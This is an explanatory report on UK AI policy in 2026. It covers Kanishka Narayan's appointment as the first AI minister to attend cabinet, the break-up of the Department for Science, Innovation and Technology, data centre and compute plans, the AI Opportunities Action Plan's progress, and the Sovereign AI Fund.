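# The UK's first cabinet-level AI minister and the government's AI growth agenda in 2026

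## The AI growth plans Burnham inherited

Kanishka Narayan is the British minister for artificial intelligence (AI). In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, made Narayan the first AI minister to attend cabinet, though not as a full member. In the same week Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had run AI policy since 2023.

Burnham also inherited many unfinished policies. The previous prime minister, Keir Starmer, had treated AI as a route to economic growth. His government had set up a fund of up to £500 million for British AI companies, designated five areas for data centres and sought investment from American technology firms. Most of this originated in DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), a list of 50 recommendations that the technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote for the government.

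### Data centres, chips and electricity

A data centre is a building that houses computers for storing and processing data. A card payment, a hospital record or a question to a chatbot will usually pass through one. Christina Christopoulou of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, told MPs in the Environmental Audit Committee's *Risks and opportunities to the sustainability of data centres in the UK* (2026) that a data centre contains racks of computing and networking equipment, an electricity supply, and back-up power to keep the service running around the clock. About a third of the energy goes on cooling, according to *What are data centres and how sustainable are they?* (2026), a briefing from POST, Parliament's science and technology office. POST also reports that the UK has about 450 large data centres, with more capacity in London than in the rest of Great Britain.

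AI data centres differ from older ones mainly in their chips. An ordinary computer relies on a central processing unit (CPU), which handles many kinds of task but only a few at a time. A graphics processing unit (GPU) does a huge number of simple calculations at once. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images, and AI developers adopted them because AI models also rely on masses of simple arithmetic. A single H100, a GPU made by the American company Nvidia, costs up to £36,000, according to DSIT (2025). Training a large model, which means building it from enormous amounts of data, takes thousands of these chips working together for long periods. Using the finished model to answer questions, known as inference, takes far less computation each time but happens constantly. The consultancy McKinsey projected for DSIT that inference would grow from 16% of British demand for computing power in 2023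 to between 57% and 71% in 2035.

Policymakers call this processing power "compute". Officials measure it by calculation speed and by electrical power. An exaFLOP is a quintillion calculations per second (a one followed by 18 zeros). A megawatt (MW) measures the rate at which a data centre uses electricity, while a megawatt-hour (MWh) measures the amount it uses over time. A data centre that draws 100 MW uses 100 MWh in an hour and 2,400 MWh in a day. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a million MWh.

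Researchers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital used 8 to 16 GPUs for a month to build a model that diagnoses eye disease. In its evidence, DSIT estimated that this took 2.3 to 4.6 MWh of energy, and that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, required between 10 and 100 MW of power. Even at 10 MW, training GPT-4 would use more energy in half an hour than the eye model took in total.

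Developers announce data centres in megawatts, which measure the maximum power a site can draw. NESO, the body that operates Britain's electricity system, has forecast 5.2 GW of data centre capacity in 2030, using just over 20 TWh a year. At full capacity, those data centres would use more than 45 TWh, so NESO is assuming that they draw less than half their maximum on average. Estimates of current use also differ depending on whether they are based on capacity or metered consumption. NESO worked from capacity and estimated 7.6 TWh for 2023, while government statisticians matched data centres to their electricity meters and found 4.1 TWh (Shah, 2026, *Data centre electricity consumption in Great Britain, 2020*). For 2024 the metered figure was 4.5 TWh, or 2% of the electricity that Great Britain took from the grid, excluding the server rooms that organisations run for themselves. London and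 the South East accounted for 77% of that 4.5 TWh, and in Slough, west of London, data centres used almost two-thirds of all grid electricity.

Starmer's government forecast in DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) that the country would need at least 6 GW of AI-capable data centres by 2030, three times the capacity then available. That estimate of need is higher than the 5.2 GW that NESO forecasts for data centres of every kind. Electricity is a major obstacle. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, noted that some projects face a fifteen-year wait for a grid connection and that industrial electricity costs three times as much in Britain as in the US.

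### The case for building AI in Britain

Ministers made two arguments for the policy, one about growth and one about power.

The growth argument starts from the idea that the economy gets bigger if workers can do more in an hour with AI. Clifford put the possible gain at £400 billion by 2030, a figure from a report by the consultancy Public First on Google's impact in the UK. The figure describes the benefit of *using* AI at work, and a British firm could get much of that benefit from a model running in Virginia or Norway. It therefore supports encouraging adoption much more strongly than it supports building data centres in the UK.

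Clifford and DSIT gave other reasons for building data centres in the UK. The centres bring investment, can revive former industrial sites and give engineers experience of running them. Hospitals and the armed forces hold data they may be unable to send abroad, and some services, such as driverless cars, need answers faster than distant computers can provide them. A country with its own capacity can also keep critical services running if the world market is disrupted. Clifford admitted that nobody could be sure how far AI would advance, but called the investment an "asymmetric bet" because preparing too little looked much more harmful than preparing too much.

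Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, told the Environmental Audit Committee in June 2026 that the studies behind many productivity claims had recurring faults and might overstate the benefits, and that companies were playing on a fear of missing out. He also said that a full-scale data centre needs only 50 to 100 permanent staff. At the same hearing, Christopoulou said that Amazon expected its £8 billion of British investment between 2024 and 2028 to add up to £14 billion to GDP, an estimate from the company's own research. Birtwistle's point about jobs seems harder to answer, since most data centre work is in construction, though it does not affect the arguments about security or sensitive data.

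The second argument is about bargaining power. In June 2026, Liz Kendall, Starmer's last technology secretary, said in *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week* that five companies control 70% of the world's AI compute, and that Britain needed more control over a technology that had become a source of economic and military strength. In an April speech quoted in Government Technology's *Tech secretary calls for greater control over AI to protect national security*, she said that leverage comes from being "an indispensable partner", which meant backing British companies that make something other countries need rather than seeking self-sufficiency. Narayan, then a junior minister, had already argued more bluntly that ownership had to come before influence, saying in *Minister Narayan AI speech at Founders Forum* that British technology had "to get to the front of the bus" before it could steer.

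Cavanaugh and Singer agree that British AI companies could give the government something to trade for access to American and Chinese systems. Their best example of leverage that already works is not a company or a data centre, however. It is the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, which was the only organisation outside the United States to get early access to the Mythos models of the American developer Anthropic. Expertise earned that access. Competing on volume would be hopeless in any case: the government has committed up to £2 billion to public compute between 2025 and 2030, while by DSIT's own account the largest cloud companies committed more than $300 billion to infrastructure in 2025 alone. Kendall accepted this, telling an audience in January 2026 that Britain "shouldn't try to outrun the US or China" on the size or number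 of its data centres, as reported in The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*

Both arguments depend on the word "sovereign", which people use in different senses. In a Commons debate in March 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026), one MP complained that the action plan refers repeatedly to sovereign AI and sovereign compute without defining them. The complaint is only partly fair, because Clifford did define sovereign compute as capacity that the public sector owns or allocates. He expected it to be the smallest part of the national supply, and put privately owned data centres on British soil in a separate category, "domestic compute". Six months later, DSIT's roadmap made this distinction less clear. It defined sovereignty as the ability to act independently where it matters most, and in practice asked for capacity that was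 physically in the UK and aligned with national goals, including private data centres. *Tech sovereignty*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, is stricter and limits the term to infrastructure operated, located and governed entirely within one jurisdiction. An American-owned data centre in Northumberland could therefore count as sovereign for DSIT, would normally be only domestic for Clifford, and might well fail Pinsent Masons' test. The definitions agree that the compute must be located in the UK and subject to UK jurisdiction, but not on whether its owner must also be British.

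### The action plan and its first year

Peter Kyle, Starmer's first technology secretary, told MPs that he had commissioned the plan in July 2024 (UK Parliament, *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response*, 2025). At the time, Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of high-risk science. The government published his plan and its own response on 13 January 2025.

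Clifford divided the plan into three strands. The first contains 30 of the 50 recommendations and covers the compute, data, skilled people and workable regulation that AI development needs. Clifford asked the government to expand the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded supercomputers for researchers and start-ups, at least twentyfold by 2030. He proposed AI Growth Zones, where data centres would get planning decisions and electricity faster. He also wanted a National Data Library to open up public datasets, continued support for the AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute), and a reform of copyright law to make it easier to train models on text and data.

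The second strand has 19 recommendations on adoption, most of them about the public sector. Government departments tend to run small AI trials that never spread. To fix this, Clifford proposed "Scan > Pilot > Scale", which meant keeping track of what AI can do, testing promising uses quickly, and then paying to extend the successes across the country. He also wanted the state to use its purchasing power to help young British suppliers.

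The third strand is the most ambitious, though it contains only one recommendation. Clifford wrote that Britain should be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker", with national champions at the frontier of the technology. Because private investors were unlikely to fund a new challenger to the leading companies without help, he called for a state unit that could invest in firms, offer them compute and data, and bring their founders to Britain. He modelled it on Japan's trade ministry and Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s, both known for steering industry directly.

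A year later, DSIT's progress update, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), published that January, reported that the government had met 38 of the 50 commitments, or 76%. This is the government's own assessment, and the prime minister's data science team built the public dashboard that tracks it. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) graded the result "a solid C", perhaps a B minus, and noted that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation.

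The score also gives every recommendation the same weight, so publishing guidelines counts as much as creating the investment unit. It also depends heavily on wording, because Clifford asked the government to "establish" growth zones and "create" a unit, both of which it can do before any data centre opens or any company grows. DSIT acknowledged this when it listed the work still to do, which included taking the growth zones "from designation to delivery".

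Some of the first year's results were already in use. About a third of chest X-rays in the National Health Service, 2.4 million scans, now had AI assistance. The AI Security Institute had tested 30 advanced models. Isambard-AI, a new supercomputer at the University of Bristol, started work in July 2025. Public AI compute rose from 2 to 21 exaFLOPs between 2024 and 2025, according to the infographic version of DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), but that is a twentieth of the 2030 target of 420 exaFLOPs. The same document puts investment since January 2025 at £68 billion, though this is money that companies have pledged and could still delay or withdraw.

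### DSIT and the change of prime minister

DSIT was behind nearly all of this. Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, created it in February 2023 so that science and technology would no longer be represented in cabinet by a department with other priorities. By 2026 it housed the AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies, and it ran the government's digital services, online safety policy and most public research funding. In its last annual report, published on 14 July 2026, DSIT (2026) put its share of public research and development spending at £58.5 billion over four years. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, wrote that many people respected the department and that it had gathered civil servants with expertise. He also quoted Gavin Freeguard, formerly of the Institute for Government think tank,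 who listed low morale, constant restructuring and slow progress among its faults.

Starmer resigned on 20 July 2026, two years after winning a landslide election. Burnham, a former mayor of Greater Manchester, took office the same day as the seventh prime minister since 2016. In his first speech, *'Circuit breaker for Britain'* (Burnham, 2026), he promised help with the cost of living, a transfer of power out of Westminster, and stronger public control over life's essentials. He did not mention AI. The next day he told his cabinet that it would be a "cost-of-living" government (Lawless, 2026, *UK's new prime minister gathers his Cabinet after sweeping away Starmer supporters*). Ball names three priorities for the new administration: the cost of living, devolution to the regions, and the long-running crisis in funding social care for elderly and disabled people. He contrasts them with Starmer's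 emphasis on growth, which Starmer had repeatedly said would depend partly on AI.

These priorities leave room for the plans Burnham inherited, but they change what the plans have to deliver. He wants to move economic power away from London, so he has a reason to support data centres in Wales or the North East if they employ local people. He has also promised to lower living costs, so he has a reason to worry about electricity prices. Birtwistle had told MPs in June that fears of higher energy bills were already weakening support for data centres in the United States and Ireland. Burnham also said he would use public procurement to back British industry, which is close to what Clifford had recommended for AI. Around the time he took office, the New Statesman discussed a Financial Times report that his team was planning a "reset" of AI strategy, with less courting of the big American cloud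 companies and more effort to build British alternatives. Burnham promised a ten-year plan for the country later in the year.

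## Narayan's appointment and the break-up of the technology department

Burnham became prime minister on Monday 20 July 2026 and named most of his cabinet that evening. Officials published the list, *Ministerial Appointments* (2026), on the government's website at 18:15 and kept adding to it until shortly before midnight. A copy saved at 23:18 lists Narayan as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, working jointly in the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government, and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). A copy from 22:41 the next evening lists his second department as the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST), the enlarged business department under Jonathan Reynolds, instead of DCMS.

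The change may simply have corrected a mistake, but it affected the job because DCMS was about to take over the government's digital services and online safety policy, and DBIST the fund for British AI companies.

The government broke up DSIT over the same two days, and accounts differ on the date. Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* (2026) puts it on Burnham's first day. The decision was visible by then, because Reynolds's new title included science and innovation and nobody had become technology secretary. Baroness Smith of Basildon, the leader of the House of Lords, formally announced it on 21 July in a written statement (HLWS298) on Burnham's behalf. According to Markson (2026), in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*, the statement brought the changes into practical effect that day "where possible". The government published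 a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, on 22 July. Burnham took office on 20 July, when DSIT was almost three and a half years old, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*, wrongly has him taking office on 21 July and DSIT less than two years old.

### From junior minister to the cabinet table

Narayan comes from Muzaffarpur, in the Indian state of Bihar, and moved to Britain with his parents when he was 12, according to Ekantipur's *यी हुन् एआई मन्त्री बनाउने देश* (2026), a Nepali article on countries with AI ministers. The business magazine Raconteur reports that he studied at Eton, Oxford and Stanford and worked as a civil servant. *'Fantastic news' as Burnham brings Britain's AI minister into Cabinet* (Koopman, 2026) adds that he had careers in business and finance. He became the Labour MP for the Vale of Glamorgan, in South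 Wales, in July 2024.

Starmer made Narayan minister for AI and online safety in September 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Who is Kanishka Narayan?* (2026). He worked under Kendall at DSIT, and his brief also included the AI Security Institute and semiconductors. Burnham promoted him to minister of state, the middle of the three main ministerial ranks, and brought him into cabinet meetings. His brief also narrowed, because online safety went to DCMS. Stanciuc quotes Narayan's public statement that Burnham wanted him in cabinet meetings "as minister for AI, a sign of his deep commitment to AI's importance".

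Narayan attends cabinet but is not a full member. *Ministerial Appointments* says that Bridget Phillipson, the minister for women and equalities, "will remain a full member of Cabinet", whereas Narayan and four others, including the attorney general and the second most senior Treasury minister, "will attend Cabinet". Ministers who attend can join the discussion, which gives them some influence because the cabinet rarely votes and the prime minister sums up what it has agreed. But attending does not give a minister a department to run. Most full members are secretaries of state, who run departments, control their budgets and hold most of the legal powers that Parliament gives to ministers. Narayan works under two senior ministers, Reynolds at DBIST and Louise Haigh at the Cabinet Office.

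Narayan is the first AI minister to attend cabinet. Several outlets called him Britain's first AI minister, but he had already been minister for AI for ten months. Koopman calls Britain the first country in Europe with a dedicated cabinet-level AI minister, but *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026), by the American law firm Akin, describes Britain as following France and Canada, which had already created senior AI posts.

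France has had a minister for AI and digital affairs since September 2024, ranked below a senior minister. Canada's minister of AI and digital innovation, appointed in May 2025, is a full member of the cabinet. Britain is therefore first in Europe only if the French post is excluded because it also covers digital affairs. That seems a thin distinction, given that Narayan also ranks below senior ministers. The United Arab Emirates appointed an AI minister in 2017, before any of these countries.

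### Who controls what

The government divided DSIT's work between three departments. Science and innovation went to DBIST, which officials have abbreviated to BIST since 27 July. Telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service, which builds and runs online public services, went to DCMS under Lisa Nandy. AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office.

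Burnham also created the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet (OPMC), which combines 10 Downing Street with the parts of the Cabinet Office that directly serve the prime minister and the cabinet. Antonia Romeo, the country's most senior civil servant, runs the OPMC, which includes a new AI taskforce. Some official documents place the AI Security Institute in the Cabinet Office and others place it in the OPMC, but either way it is now close to the prime minister.

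The fact sheet does not assign a department to the Sovereign AI Unit or the AI Growth Zones, the two best-known parts of the growth policy. Baroness Anderson, a Cabinet Office minister, told the House of Lords on 21 July that the unit would move to DBIST, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. Raconteur, however, reports that DBIST and the Cabinet Office share the governance of the Sovereign AI Fund. Both could be true, since Narayan works in both departments, but Anderson's answer is the better evidence for where the unit sits.

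AI adoption is also easy to misread because it appears under two departments. The Cabinet Office leads on adoption in the public sector. Tom Loosemore, a co-founder of the Government Digital Service whom Ball cites, also lists AI adoption and preparedness under DBIST, which presumably means adoption by businesses.

| Responsibility | Where it went | Who is in charge | Remaining doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
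| Overall AI policy | Cabinet Office, through the AI taskforce | Narayan, under Haigh | Other departments keep the parts of AI policy listed below |
| AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office/OPMC | Narayan, under Haigh | Ian Hogarth chaired it at the time of the move |
| AI taskforce | OPMC | Narayan leads it and Patrick Vallance chairs it | Vallance reports to Burnham, not to Narayan |
| Prime minister's AI adviser | OPMC, supporting the taskforce | Burnham | The July announcements name nobody |
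| Sovereign AI Unit and Fund | DBIST | Reynolds, with Narayan as a minister in the department | Raconteur reports shared governance with the Cabinet Office |
| AI Growth Zones | The fact sheet names no lead department | Angela Rayner for planning, Miatta Fahnbulleh for energy | The lead minister |
| AI adoption in the public sector | Cabinet Office, through the taskforce | Narayan, under Haigh | The teams that build the tools are in DCMS |
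| AI adoption by businesses | DBIST | Reynolds | The source is Loosemore's list in Ball |
| Government Digital Service and its AI incubator | DCMS | Nandy | None |
| Online safety | DCMS | Nandy | None |

The incubator in the table is a team that develops AI tools for public services. It moved to DCMS with the Government Digital Service, which it had joined in an earlier reorganisation. As a result, the minister responsible for getting the public sector to use AI does not control this team. This is one of Dunlop's main objections in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government.

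The taskforce has unusual reporting lines. Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, was science minister until the reshuffle, when he left for personal reasons. Burnham brought him back to chair the taskforce three days after officials listed his departure. Under the announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, Narayan leads the taskforce, which reports to both Narayan and Romeo, while Vallance reports directly to Burnham. The taskforce is also "based with" Haigh. This gives AI policy a second route to the prime minister, which Vallance can also use when he and Narayan disagree.

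### What Narayan can decide

Narayan's most direct authority is over people and plans. He leads the taskforce that writes and carries out the government's AI strategy, and he is the minister for the AI Security Institute. He can put proposals to the cabinet himself, which Kendall would previously have had to do for him. He also works in the same building as the officials who prepare the prime minister's decisions.

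Narayan has much less control over money. Reynolds's department includes the Sovereign AI Fund and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, whose budget Anderson put at £9.22 billion. As a DBIST minister, Narayan can influence both, but Reynolds is accountable for them. New money has to come from John Healey, the chancellor. The taskforce announcement did not include a budget or staff numbers.

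That omission matters because the government modelled the new body on the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020. *AI to power change at the heart of government* cites the earlier taskforce as proof that a strong unit answering to the prime minister can achieve "extraordinary outcomes". The Vaccine Taskforce did answer to the prime minister, but it also had billions of pounds to spend and one well-defined thing to buy. The AI taskforce has to transform public services and raise growth across the country, mostly by persuading departments that have their own budgets and priorities.

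Data centres depend almost entirely on other ministers. Narayan can argue for a site in Wales or the North East, but he cannot grant it planning permission or connect it to the grid. Planning policy belongs to Rayner's housing department, whose minister of state, Matthew Pennycook, also attends cabinet. Fahnbulleh is the energy secretary, so any change to the grid connection queue or industrial electricity prices has to go through her. Burnham moved strategy on local growth and devolution from Rayner's department to No. 10 North, his new office in Manchester, so growth zones have one more body to deal with.

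DBIST also gained the Investment Security Unit from the Cabinet Office. The unit administers the law that lets ministers block foreign takeovers on security grounds. If an American company tried to buy a British AI firm backed by the Sovereign AI Fund, one department would hold both the government's investment and its power to stop the sale. This is an advantage of the new arrangement, though again Reynolds runs the department.

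Joint appointments may close some of the gaps. Besides Narayan, the final list in *Ministerial Appointments* puts Blair McDougall in both DBIST and the energy department, and Baroness Lloyd of Effra in both DBIST and DCMS. Both are junior ministers, however, and can settle only the disputes their secretaries of state leave to them. Ball wrote at the end of July that it was unclear how much of AI policy Narayan would oversee day to day.

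### The case for breaking up DSIT

The government's main reason for the break-up, given in HLWS298, is that technology and innovation are "not separate sectors of our economy" but the basis of all industry, culture and public services. A separate department might therefore encourage others to leave technology to it. City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’* quotes Anderson telling the Lords that science and technology should not be "an isolated issue". It also reports Reynolds's argument that research would reach the market more easily if one department handled research, business and trade.

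While the government dispersed most technology policy to embed it, it centralised AI strategy to improve coordination. Baroness Smith said the scale of change called for "a strategic, whole-of-government approach from the centre", according to Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?* A central team can set direction while departments do the work, but this arrangement needs a strong centre, and the government put the Sovereign AI Unit, the digital service and the AI incubator outside it.

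Several people who knew the old structure well supported the change. Greg Clark, a former Conservative science minister, wrote that government "has too many silos" and that reuniting science with business could make both more effective. George Freeman, a former DSIT science minister, welcomed the department's end because he thought it had neglected technologies other than AI. He told Times Higher Education that research needed to support satellites in Glasgow and semiconductors in South Wales, and described DSIT as "an AI deep-tech department focused on Google". Diana Beech, a former DSIT adviser, said scientists had become too comfortable making their case to people who already agreed with them. She also thought science would gain from having two advocates in the cabinet room, Reynolds and Narayan.

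DSIT had other weaknesses. Computer Weekly lists a succession of interim leaders, frequent changes of digital minister and difficulty getting other departments to cooperate. Dunlop, who opposed the abolition, accepts that DSIT lacked influence at first and had trouble filling senior posts after it absorbed the digital teams in 2024. Gavin Freeguard, whom Ball quoted on the department's other faults, also thought it was too attached to American technology companies and AI hype.

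The most useful evidence comes from the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, because it examined DSIT's digital work before anyone knew that Burnham would close the department. *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* (Trendall, 2026) quotes the committee's report, which concluded that "the Cabinet Office should have housed the digital centre, not DSIT". The MPs reasoned that digital work affects every public body, so it belongs in the department that coordinates all of them. This supports moving public-sector AI adoption to the Cabinet Office, but not moving the Government Digital Service to DCMS, which has even less authority over other departments than DSIT had.

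It is unclear who first proposed abolishing DSIT. City AM, citing unnamed people familiar with the discussions, reported that the idea began in the Cabinet Office and that Burnham's team then approved it. Ben Johnson, a former DSIT adviser, told the paper that "it came from the cabinet secretary" and that central officials had resented losing their digital teams in 2024. Downing Street and DSIT declined to comment. If the aim was to recover those teams, it largely failed, since the digital service went to DCMS, though the Cabinet Office took over AI strategy and the AI Security Institute.

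### The objections

Opposition to the break-up began before Burnham had confirmed it. Julian David of the trade body techUK and Dom Hallas of the lobby group Startup Coalition called it the "wrong change at the wrong time" in a joint letter. They warned that it would slow down the AI Security Institute, the Sovereign AI Fund, the digital service and UKRI. Matt Clifford, the action plan's author, said it "would be a big mistake" to tie up senior technology officials in a reorganisation. Ian Hogarth, the chair of the AI Security Institute, wrote that such changes "basically distract departments for a year". Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders* (2026) collected these reactions.

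All four had reasons to prefer DSIT. Clifford's plan depended on it, Hogarth's institute was part of it, and the two lobby groups had spent three years building relationships with its officials. They may still be right, particularly about delay, which has a recent precedent. Starmer moved the Government Digital Service from the Cabinet Office to DSIT in July 2024. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that delays from that move, together with changing priorities, had "hamstrung" the government's plans for digital services. The MPs thought DSIT was the wrong home for the service but advised against moving it back, because they considered another upheaval at that stage of the parliament unrealistic. The service has now moved twice in two years, the second time under Burnham.

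Estimates of the delay vary, and none is a measurement. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, told peers on 21 July that any organisation would need 12 months to settle, which he equated with three generations of frontier AI models. Raconteur cites industry estimates of six months. A consultant who works closely with the government told Ball that he did not expect to get any work done before September or October. The confusion began at once. In the week of the reshuffle, BCS, the professional body for computing, was launching a government-backed consortium on AI auditing. Penketh wrote in *All change in government departments for the tech sector* that BCS was still waiting to hear which department the consortium would belong to.

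The delay may affect some bodies less than others. The AI Security Institute moved as a single team and kept its purpose, so it could in principle continue testing models while officials sorted out the rest. A growth zone needs decisions from several departments, so it is more exposed if officials in one of them do not yet know who is responsible. When Tarassenko asked for reassurance about the institute and the Sovereign AI Unit, Anderson pointed to Narayan's place in cabinet, which addresses concerns about priority but not about lost time.

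Cost is a weaker objection. Dunlop, citing a 2019 Institute for Government report by Durrant and Tetlow, wrote that a reorganisation can cost "hundreds of millions of pounds". That total covers direct expenses, such as new computer systems and aligning civil servants' salaries, and the work lost while staff adjust. Raconteur cites the institute's much lower figure for upfront costs alone, at least £15 million for each new department. The institute based both figures on reorganisations in general, not on the break-up of DSIT. DBIST and DCMS already had buildings and computer systems, which should reduce the initial cost, though differences in pay could raise it. Even £300 million would be only about 2% of DSIT's £13.9 billion budget for 2025–26.

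Hogarth also warned that civil servants leave after reorganisations that seem random. The risk is greatest among technical specialists, who can easily find better-paid work in industry. Tom Skinner, a former DSIT adviser who called the abolition "an act of national self-harm", considered the department's recruitment of experts one of its main achievements. Hogarth's warning is a plausible prediction, and counting resignations from the former DSIT teams would test it.

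The objection that will last longest is that the break-up divides authority over AI. Johnson told Times Higher Education that DSIT had kept the people working on supply chains, research and regulation in one place, and that "just one minister cannot bring together" everything the government does on AI. Johnson, Clifford and Hallas all welcomed Narayan's appointment but criticised the structure around him. Clifford called the appointment "fantastic", and Hallas said that if anyone could make up for the loss of DSIT, it was Narayan.

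Johnson expected science and AI to lose out to steel and workers' rights for a business secretary's attention. Edward Heath created a large Department of Trade and Industry in 1970, but later governments broke up departments of this kind, partly because bigger sectors crowded out smaller ones, according to Institute for Government research cited by Raconteur. This time, though, science has the bigger budget. DSIT spent about £14 billion a year and the old business department about £4 billion, and UKRI alone, now in DBIST, has more than twice the old department's budget. Vivienne Stern of Universities UK saw the size of the science budget as a danger, because a business secretary would face "immense pressure" to spend research money on the problems of the day.

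It is harder to judge how much influence a central unit has over other departments, because the evidence from the Government Digital Service is mixed. Ball attributes its early success after 2011 to its position in the Cabinet Office, which let it force changes on reluctant departments. Dunlop recalls that it later struggled to transform services from the same position. A central position seems to help when the prime minister and senior ministers are willing to use it. Narayan's influence therefore depends heavily on Burnham's interest in AI. Hannah White, the Institute for Government's chief executive, welcomed the OPMC as "long overdue" because it would help Burnham deliver his priorities, but in July he had not yet named AI as one of them.

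Some peers asked whether the new structure reflected any strategy. The Liberal Democrat Mike Dixon told the Lords that leading companies were spending about £500 billion on AI in 2026 and that Britain's spending was roughly 0.3% of that. He asked whether the government was choosing to concentrate on its strengths or still trying to lead in everything. Anderson answered that technology would drive economic growth and that growth was a priority, but did not say which approach the government was taking.

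### Parliament's questions and the record since July

MPs asked for details almost immediately. The Business and Trade Committee wrote to Reynolds on 22 July to ask about his department's remit, the budgets it would receive and its ministers' duties, according to the summary in Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Secretary of State* (2026). Dame Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Reynolds, Nandy and Haigh on 3 August.

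*Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (Markson, 2026) reports that Onwurah asked whether a press list of where each DSIT team would go was accurate, when each team would finish moving, and when the government would announce ministers' final responsibilities. She also asked whether digital infrastructure and online safety would still have dedicated ministers. DSIT had confirmed the list to Computer Weekly, but ministers had not confirmed it to Parliament, and Onwurah said this concerned "thousands of civil servants" as well as her committee. She accepted that embedding technology across government "has merit" but warned of fragmented delivery.

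Two weeks after the reshuffle, the government had not confirmed who was science minister. The Labour Party had named Chris McDonald on LinkedIn, but Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026) reported that DBIST had repeatedly declined to confirm his appointment. Onwurah set a deadline of 21 August for replies, but none of the three secretaries of state appears to have published one.

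In the next appointment to the new structure, on 23 September, the government made Jade Leung vice-chair of the AI Security Institute and security adviser to the AI taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Holding both posts, Leung can take what the institute learns from testing models directly to the people who write AI policy. DSIT had provided that link by having both groups in one department.

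Narayan's speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), focused on security. The Cabinet Office and DBIST published it jointly, a sign that he was working across both departments, as Burnham had intended. Copyright, by contrast, was not mentioned when he was appointed, as World IP Review noted in *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK’s first Cabinet-level AI Minister*.

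The Treasury made the largest announcement of the autumn on 24 October, when Healey presented a package to spread the benefits of AI across the country, help British AI firms to grow and protect the public from threats. Narayan and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, put their names to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) alongside Healey's. Opponents of the technology department's abolition had feared that AI would slip down the agenda, but the package suggests that it had not. The package also fits the division of power set up in July, in which the AI minister can help to shape a spending plan but the chancellor decides on and announces it.

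By then Burnham was taking a more public interest in AI himself. On 30 November he appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, and called on countries to agree urgently that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He also sent the committee a letter on AI that day.

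## The Sovereign AI Fund

The Sovereign AI Fund is the part of the growth policy that invests public money directly in companies. The government uses it to buy shares in young British AI firms, much as Clifford recommended when he called for national champions.

DSIT set up the Sovereign AI Unit, the team behind the fund, in November 2025 and gave it up to £500 million. BusinessCloud reported that ministers had named James Wise as its chair in a batch of AI announcements the week before that month's Budget. Wise comes from Balderton, a London venture capital firm. Such firms buy stakes in young companies, expecting many to fail and a few to grow enough to cover the losses. Kendall opened the fund on 16 April 2026 at the offices of Wayve, a British self-driving company.

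Neither the launch announcement nor the published strategy gives a period in which the fund must spend its £500 million. It is also unclear how much of the money is for buying shares. At the launch, described in the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, ministers also offered start-ups £282 million in research and development support. If that comes out of the £500 million, about £218 million is left for shares.

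The government has since added to the total, but its figures for the increase differ. On 24 October HM Treasury promised the fund another £60 million for direct investment. A month later, the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2026) put the increase in the 28 October Budget at £140 million. The larger figure may include money for contracts or grants, though neither department has explained the gap. Either sum is a small part of the Budget's funding for AI safety and British technology firms, which Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) puts at £700 million or more.

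### Who decides, and what companies get

Suzanne Ashman, who spent a decade investing at the London venture firms LocalGlobe and Latitude, joined in May 2026 to lead the fund as managing partner, according to Sovereign AI (2026). Joséphine Kant, formerly of the American start-up investor Y Combinator, works with her on investments.

An investment committee, not ministers, chooses the companies. Kendall (2026), in *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, said the committee makes its own decisions "free from political interference". According to Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026), the fund also has "delegated authority", which normally means it can approve deals without sending each one to a minister. Kendall did not name the committee's members or say whether an unusually large deal would need a minister's consent.

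The team looks for companies in five fields: computing hardware and infrastructure, new kinds of AI model, health, scientific discovery, and AI safety and testing. The chancellor added a sixth, physical and industrial AI, in the Budget. Companies that want free computing time apply through an open competition. The fund judges them on strategic relevance, technical quality, potential to grow and need for the hardware.

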